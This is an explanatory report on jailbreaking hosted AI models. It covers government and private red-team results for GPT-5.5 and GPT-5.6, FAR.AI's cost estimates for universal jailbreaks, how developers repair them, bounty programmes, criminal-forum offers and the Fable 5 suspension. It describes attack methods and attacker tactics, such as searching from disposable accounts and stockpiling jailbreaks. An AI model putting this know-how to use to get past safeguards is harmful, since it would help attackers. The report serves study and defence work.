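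A fix also can't take back what an attacker has already obtained. Organizations running SharePoint servers could at least cancel stolen keys by replacing them. An AI developer can close a user's account but can't withdraw dangerous instructions the user has saved.

The third delay is likely to be the most serious for a hosted model. Microsoft's first patch for the login flaw recognised a known attack but missed a slight variation, and a classifier trained on one reported jailbreak can fail in the same way. Microsoft ended the delay by correcting the faulty code. A model developer usually cannot find a single cause to correct, so it has to keep training against new variations, and the delay may last until it retires the model.

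## How fast jailbreaks are found and repaired: the tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not confirm that the final repair worked. When AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch.

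### Six hours for GPT-5.5

The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that developing the jailbreak took about six hours. A configuration problem then stopped AISI from checking OpenAI's final set of safeguards, so how well the repair worked is not publicly known.

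The six-hour figure applies to specialists. AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, has its own software for sending a model thousands of automated prompts. A beginner would first need to develop those skills and tools, though a government could hire people who already have them.

### New jailbreaks in every round for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cycle in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI often developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without any loss of skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

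AISI had information that a real attacker would lack. It could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, it knew the exact wording of the policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI does not estimate how much time this saved. But if an outsider needed twenty times as long as the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5, one expert could still finish in three weeks of full-time work, about as long as the developers in RAND's study typically took to build an exploit for a flaw they had already found.

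OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. It then tested the best jailbreak from this search on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, using CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Test on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
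| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, before the repair | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, after the repair | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike some of those in Anthropic's tests. Buyers, hoarders and defenders therefore can't assume that jailbroken answers will be poor.

OpenAI describes its response to a reported jailbreak as "reproduce, mitigate and retest". Its staff run the attack to confirm it works, change the safeguards, and run it again. The fall from 10% to 0% resulted from one such cycle. It shows that this attack stopped working on these tasks, but a different technique could still succeed.

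Starting on 3 June, four private companies with similar inside access also tested the safeguards. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch. The system card came out on 9 July, so each repair must have taken about five weeks at most.

The safeguards were weaker for cyber requests than for biology. On OpenAI's own set of difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. Cyber requests are probably harder to sort because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. The cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol already blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they hinder some harmless users.

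### Are jailbreaks getting harder to find?

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to find. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42.

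That comparison covers one pair of models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies reports that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. He credits the improvement to developers' engineering work, so a developer that neglects its safeguards can release a very capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

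The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 doesn't belong in this series, because that test was about cyberattacks. Better tools may also reduce the human time needed to find a jailbreak, even as safeguards improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appears harder to jailbreak. It refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden help and preserved the model's skill. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits, and it added safeguards against them.

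The private companies' result is good news for OpenAI, since outside testers had found problems in GPT-5.6. But the card reports no jailbreak testing by AISI, which had succeeded every time against the earlier model.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has estimated the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in June and July 2026. They started from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

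Each combination had to pass three rounds. The requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 new ones. To count as a universal jailbreak, it then had to succeed on at least three quarters of all 72 requests for that subject.

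| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Automated graders scored the answers. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. The graders did not check whether the harmful advice was accurate.

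The $58 is the cost of the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, then tests any promising one on about a hundred. Allowing for many of the successes being near-copies of each other, they estimated that the attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. Biology was the exception, since neither model had a universal jailbreak there in this analysis.

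The estimated cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on the method of calculation. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 by simple division and $206 with the fuller model. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and both exclude wages and the cost of replacing closed accounts. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not necessarily what anyone has paid for one.

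The figure of over $14,000 comes from a statistical limit. If none of 1,000 random attempts succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues use this limit to estimate that an attacker would probably have to spend at least about $14,200. The estimate applies only to an attacker who searches at random through the same building blocks. They left out methods that adapt to a model's responses. These methods cost more and can work better against strong defences.

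Adaptive searches also accounted for most of the successful attacks on Anthropic's models in AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks.

GPT-5.5 shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak can be weak evidence that none exists. FAR.AI found none in that model either, although AISI had jailbroken it in six hours that spring. OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, FAR.AI's test would probably have missed a technique that took AISI's specialists several hours to develop.

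### Why an attacker need not stockpile a $58 jailbreak

A stockpile saves its owner the cost and delay of finding a replacement. Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and expects to need one again in six months. Keeping it unused would save at most a couple of hundred dollars in search costs, and only if it still worked then. The attacker might as well use it now and look for another later. Operation Zero typically promised Peter Williams about $250,000 for an exploit component, so carelessly losing one would cost over a thousand times as much.

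Attackers may still have reason to keep a jailbreak that is easy to find, because searching for one can attract attention. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5. Trying 16 combinations on eight requests each, then testing the successful one on about a hundred, means sending over 200 plainly harmful requests to the developer's servers. An attacker planning an important operation might prefer to search early from disposable accounts and use the result later from a clean one.

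The case for saving a jailbreak is stronger for the best-defended models, where finding a replacement could take an expert days or weeks. A government could easily spare an expert for that long, but the delay could matter in the middle of an operation. Timm and colleagues warn, however, that someone refused by one model can try others, so a jailbreak of a strong model is worth saving mainly for help that weaker ones cannot give.

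### Are jailbreaks scarce or plentiful?

Schneier and Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. For jailbreaks, the answer differs by model. They are very dense on Grok 4.5, where 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject. But many combinations share the same few ideas. The expert's combinations did best on the same models and subjects as the random ones, so they probably exploited the same weak points more effectively. A developer that fixed those weak points could disable hundreds of jailbreaks at once.

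The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 suggests that this is possible. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol were hard to find by recombining public techniques, but AISI found many. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. A well-resourced attacker is more like AISI than like FAR.AI's random search, but lacks AISI's inside access. They could probably keep finding new jailbreaks for a model like GPT-5.6, so they would have less need to hoard them than someone with a rare iPhone exploit.

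### How developers repair a jailbreak

To repair a jailbreak, developers usually collect prompts that used it, generate variations on them, and train a classifier to block them while letting harmless prompts through. A quicker option is to lower the existing classifier's threshold for blocking, which stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Developers can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked by being stricter only with risky accounts, as OpenAI is with Astra.

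Retraining the model itself to refuse takes more work, but OpenAI relied more on it for Astra. Any repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once, as would a faulty update.

Some jailbreaks come from ordinary software bugs, which engineers can fix permanently. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifier can create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

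Most repairs only block a pattern of attack. A classifier learns to recognize the attack, but the model behind it would still respond. OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded 83% of the time when the blocking was off, so stopping it depended on the layers around the model. Retraining changes the model itself, but only makes it more likely to refuse prompts that resemble its training examples. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked well-known prompts word for word, so for their tests they kept the idea behind each prompt and rewrote the wording.

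### From *Rapid Response* to continuous updates

Researchers can measure how far a repair extends beyond the reported prompt. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt. Their paper, *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers concentrate on reacting quickly instead of trying to build a perfect defence. They tested six known jailbreak methods on three models, each protected by a classifier that read incoming prompts. In the hardest version of the test, the defender saw only one successful example of each method. Another AI model wrote 1,000 variations on each method, and the defender retrained the classifier on them.

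This reduced the success rate of the same methods on new requests by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. If both kinds of attack had worked half the time before the repair, the original would afterwards work about once in 500 attempts and the altered version about once in 31. An attacker with automated tools could easily make 31 attempts, although each one gives the developer another chance to notice. The best repair method barely increased refusals of harmless requests.

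The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are far out of date, so its percentages are a poor guide to today's safeguards. But the result for altered versions matters for stockpiles, because a stored jailbreak can stop working when somebody reports a different technique that resembles it. Rediscovery rates from software would therefore underestimate how quickly a stockpile of jailbreaks loses its value, unless the techniques in it are unusual.

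Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards by reviewing the model's answers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposed two methods for detecting new jailbreaks, which *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) summarises. The first is a detector that keeps retraining on its own predictions, which saves people from labelling new examples but could also reinforce its mistakes. The second checks whether a prompt makes a model answer requests already known to be harmful. This could catch a technique that looks unlike any seen before, because it tests what the prompt does.

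*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* presents a detector that uses the model's internal activity to detect when a new kind of jailbreak has appeared in the traffic. The detector does not determine whether any single prompt succeeded. It gathers evidence over a series of prompts, so it would probably miss an attacker who used a new technique only once or twice.

Other recent systems automate the whole cycle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small classifier in commercial use through six rounds of updates. Software agents monitor live traffic for new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful request, then update the classifier with little human help. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that updates its knowledge at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly, by searching for new datasets and research papers on jailbreaks. It also saves prompts that pass its first check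 but produce answers that fail the second, and uses them in the next update. Neither system can learn directly from a jailbreak that an attacker has kept secret and not yet used.

### How long repairs take

Developers publish much less about repair times than software makers do.

| Jailbreaks | Published repair time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | None | Several updates, which AISI could not verify |
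| AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | None, but before launch | Specific jailbreaks addressed; AISI expected similar ones |
| Private companies' findings on GPT-5.6 | About five weeks at most | All addressed, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's own findings on GPT-6 Astra | None | Safeguards added; testing continues |

OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks, according to *Path to Astra*, but OpenAI's accounts of these tests do not give the time between a report and a repair. The five-week limit is shorter than the 53 days Microsoft took to patch SharePoint, but the comparison is weak because OpenAI was repairing an unreleased product, had the testers at hand, and did not have to remove the underlying cause.

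Someone holding a secret jailbreak would care more about how often developers replace their models than about these times. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days apart. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. An attacker who always needed the newest model might therefore get about two months from a jailbreak, whereas half of the exploits RAND studied survived five years.

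OpenAI knew about those jailbreaks and could train against them, which it could not do with a secret one. But it also tested Astra on prompts that AI attackers had written to break earlier GPT models, and half of these came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused most of them even without its outer safeguards. A stored jailbreak that OpenAI had never seen would therefore have had a poor chance of still working on Astra, unless it was much better than the automated attackers' prompts.

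## Where jailbreaks are reported and sold: bounties and criminal forums

A jailbreak may stop working when the next model arrives, so its finder has good reason to act soon. The finder can report it to the developer, publish it or look for a buyer. Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The largest known rewards for jailbreaks are for those that unlock help with biological weapons, and finders must agree to keep the jailbreak secret to be paid.

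### The biology bounties

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened to applicants in April. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions in a fresh conversation without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI could pay smaller rewards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models.

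OpenAI invites specialists it has already vetted, and others can apply by describing their experience. Everyone it accepts signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company.

In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. To qualify, a jailbreak had to be usable for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The invitation-only round ended in May 2025, and Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme, also invitation-only. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the later maximum reward at $35,000. According to AI Frontiers, participants may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved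 ones)" outside the programme without Anthropic's consent.

Bounties are an unreliable source of income for most people who try to win them. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one of them passed all eight levels with a fully universal jailbreak. Nearly all participants won nothing, and an even split of the prize money would have given each of them about $162.

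Researchers can earn more for reporting other kinds of flaw. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's main bug bounty now pays that amount for exceptional critical findings. That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, but doesn't pay for them. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

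Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has found universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, wrote the AI Frontiers article. They think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the US government had pressured it over Fable 5, not because the risk is different. But the risk may be part of the explanation, since security staff need to know what attackers can do with a model, while few people outside specialist laboratories have a defensive use for a biology jailbreak.

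For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic already supported researchers' right to publish after coordinating with the company. Its software bounty excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them instead. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute, described several ways past Claude's safeguards in July. In December the researcher said that Anthropic was not replying and that a jailbreak still worked.

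### Why other companies exclude jailbreaks

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 96 of the companies (36%) had no reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40% paid for reports of at least some flaws. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them and eight excluded them. By contrast, AI flaws that broke an ordinary security rule, such as those that exposed another customer's data, were eligible in 91% of mentions.

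Eleven policies are too few to give a precise rate, and a company whose policy never mentions jailbreaks might still accept one. Piao and colleagues could not see the terms of private bounties, through which OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their jailbreak payments. Their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's current programme began. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks at only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic.

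Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI (2026) also excludes them from its public safety bounty, although it may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy.

Google says in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason leaves out the people a jailbroken model could help attack, who are usually not its users. The second is true, but developers regularly make partial repairs, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, and these force an attacker to look for another jailbreak.

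Meta objects that testers often cannot reproduce these flaws consistently. That is a fair reason to reject many reports, but not reports of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI counted as universal. OpenAI has argued that problems with a model are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. This is a better argument against paying for every jailbreak than against providing a way to report them.

Cost is probably another reason. FAR.AI's expert produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. At $500 each, they would have cost SpaceXAI, the model's developer, $192,500, mostly for variations on a few ideas. A developer could avoid this by paying once for each underlying weakness, as Anthropic does for software bugs, but someone would still have to decide which jailbreaks share a weakness.

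Developers are more willing to pay when the victim is their own customer. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes from sponsors including Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Contestants had to hide instructions in web pages or other material so that an AI agent reading them would act against its user. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, differs from a jailbreak because it targets the user.

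Where no programme exists, someone who finds a jailbreak has few ways to report it. Google's products have a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, but neither lets them explain a technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### A legal buyer outside the developers

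Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a programme that buys flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, compared with $15,000 for a way to extract a model's parameters. Its general terms allow it to rate some jailbreaks as high severity and pay up to $5,000 for them (0DIN, 2026).

Like an exploit broker, 0DIN resells what it buys. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, it puts findings into a scanning tool and a data feed that companies use to test their systems. But it also notifies the affected developer, offers it the full report, and publishes the flaw once it judges that mainstream models are no longer seriously affected. 0DIN sets no deadline for flaws in models, so a jailbreak that nobody repairs could stay confidential indefinitely. For flaws in applications, it gives the maker at most 120 days.

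| Channel | Who can use it | Top payment for a jailbreak | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, biology and related weapons | Invited researchers | $25,000 in 2025, reportedly $35,000 later | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Nothing | After agreeing the timing |
| 0DIN | Adults who pass identity and sanctions checks | $1,000 on its price list, $5,000 under its terms | After 0DIN's own disclosure |

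Far more criminals could profit from a cyber jailbreak than from a biology one, yet Anthropic pays no bounty for the cyber jailbreak and 0DIN pays little. A criminal buyer could therefore outbid both with a small offer.

### Offers on Telegram and criminal forums

ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, covers offers and discussions of jailbreaks up to mid-June in its *Flash Report* (2026). On 8 June, someone on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. A member of a criminal forum said that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply.

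On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, a Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have got past its restrictions on security topics. The member posted the complete jailbreak file for free, with a demonstration and instructions. ZeroFox found no offers on Telegram for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more restricted model Anthropic released with it.

These are mostly sellers' claims, and ZeroFox does not report testing any of the jailbreaks. A seller who claims to have one for almost every model may have only old prompts copied from public websites. The report identifies no exploit broker or government among the buyers. It is good evidence that people offer jailbreaks to criminals, but weak evidence that the jailbreaks work or that anyone pays much for them.

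Some groups appear to develop jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. A group that can do this has less need to buy jailbreaks, and its members can replace one that stops working.

### Why a jailbreak is hard to sell

As with an exploit, a buyer who has been shown a jailbreak can keep it and refuse to pay. Peter Williams dealt with an established broker that wanted more exploits from him, so it had some reason to pay. An anonymous jailbreak seller on Telegram has little reason to expect a second deal.

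0DIN reduces this problem by first asking for a general description of the flaw. Within three business days, it tells the finder whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it would pay, and the finder can then decide whether to send the details. This works because 0DIN has published terms and a reputation to lose. A criminal buyer could make the same promise, but the seller couldn't enforce it.

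Like the buyer of an exploit, the buyer of a jailbreak also can't be sure that no one else has it. 0DIN expects enough independent discoveries to have detailed rules for them. When two people report the same flaw of at least medium severity within seven days, they split the reward. For minor flaws, the second finder gets half the normal amount and the third gets a fifth. On a criminal forum, a competitor may even give the jailbreak away, as the member with the Fable 5 file did.

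A developer can make a jailbreak worthless overnight by updating a classifier or releasing a new model. 0DIN tests its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model, which gives a rough idea of how many survive a release. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*).

The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing. If the 11 were all among the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, about one in eight still worked after the change of model. A secret jailbreak might be more likely to keep working. Hall doesn't say how serious the surviving jailbreaks were.

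The sooner a jailbreak or exploit stops working, the less it sells for. The exploits in RAND's study lasted 6.9 years on average. If a jailbreak lasted 56 days, the time between OpenAI's publication of the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and was as valuable to a buyer each week as an average exploit, the exploit would be worth about 45 times as much. If the exploit sold for $250,000, roughly what Operation Zero promised for a typical component, the jailbreak would sell for about $5,600. A jailbreak for a weakly defended model such as Grok 4.5 should cost even less, because a buyer with the right software could find one cheaply.

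A buyer with one urgent and valuable use would pay more than this, since the total number of weeks would hardly matter. A government in that position could also employ its own specialists. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test leading models, because the work has become more technical. But he thought a student without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, so a government that couldn't hire enough experts could train people instead.

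The developer is an unusual buyer because it loses nothing when the jailbreak stops working. It pays for the information it needs to block the technique, and that information can also help protect later models. $50,000 can therefore be a sensible price for a jailbreak that a criminal could use for only a few weeks. A government that expects to use a software exploit secretly for years has more reason to outbid the software's maker.

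### Do strict terms push finders towards criminals?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that restrictive reporting rules can discourage finders from reporting jailbreaks to developers. A finder who refuses to sign an NDA, or whom the developer doesn't accept, has no safe way to report a biology jailbreak directly. Those who do sign may have to stay silent even after the developer fixes the jailbreak. Some finders will therefore publish on social media to get attention or force a quick fix, and a malicious one might sell. Anthropic itself has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could encourage black-market sales.

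There is stronger evidence that finders who dislike a bounty's terms will publish their jailbreaks than that they will sell them. Many jailbreakers already post their findings on X. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained about the NDA, and one said the work was interesting but signing was a lot to ask. That person might do something else instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave document no case of someone rejecting a bounty's terms and selling the jailbreak to criminals. The bounties with the strictest terms also pay the most, so a finder who mainly wants money has good reason to accept them. Sale seems a greater risk for cyber jailbreaks, where finders would sell because of the lack of payment, not the secrecy.

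Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have patched it, since anyone who reads about it can use it. They also have some reason to keep it secret afterward, because a slightly altered version may get past the patch and the original may still work on another company's model. FAR.AI's success with mostly public techniques supports this concern.

But that is also a reason to warn the other developers, and the NDAs don't make clear whether a finder may do so. The NDAs can also keep governments from learning about a serious weakness. Developers also have less respectable motives for secrecy. A successful jailbreak embarrasses a company that has advertised its safeguards, and legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue for negligence.

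Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Once the developer had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed, the people who found the jailbreak could describe their work in general terms. They could also warn governments and any other developer whose models were affected. These rules would address most of the safety concerns, although attackers can learn where to look from even a general description.

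### The proposed clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would fund the rewards and have a limited time to fix each jailbreak before its finder could publish it. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

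The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute has handled software flaws since 1988 and is the model for reporting AI flaws through a third party. In July 2026, researchers from six universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. People who find flaws can then report them through a channel that no single developer controls, but developers don't have to take part. The complaint about Anthropic that iGuRu.gr reported in December came from a researcher who had worked with CERT staff, so even well-connected researchers may not get a reply.

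Disputes over jailbreaks would be harder to settle than disputes over software flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed an independent panel to judge them. Cattell and her colleagues pointed out that users often cannot tell which version of a hosted model they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw after the developer repairs it. A clearinghouse would therefore have to test each jailbreak as soon as it arrived. Otherwise, a developer could change the model and then say the report was wrong or exaggerated.

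The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it a target for thieves, as Gold Eagle is. Developers could limit the damage by blocking the stolen techniques on their hosted models, but only if somebody noticed the theft.

A government team that finds a jailbreak for its own use is unlikely to give it up for $50,000 or report it to a clearinghouse. But a hobbyist who reports a similar technique may disable the government's jailbreak without knowing it exists.

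## When a government acts on a jailbreak: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The US government learned of it, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model three days after releasing it. The model returned on 1 July with a fix that blocks the technique but also interferes with harmless work more often.

### From release to withdrawal and back

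Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials what his researchers had found, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5 after Amazon flagged Mythos*. At 5.21 p.m. on the Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

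| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive alerts officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

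Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular leading AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using hosted software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

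### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration the company had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In its fuller account of 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

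Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution.

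Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she found the jailbreak easy but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed with her that the ban was absurd. He quoted her description of the test material, which was open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws.

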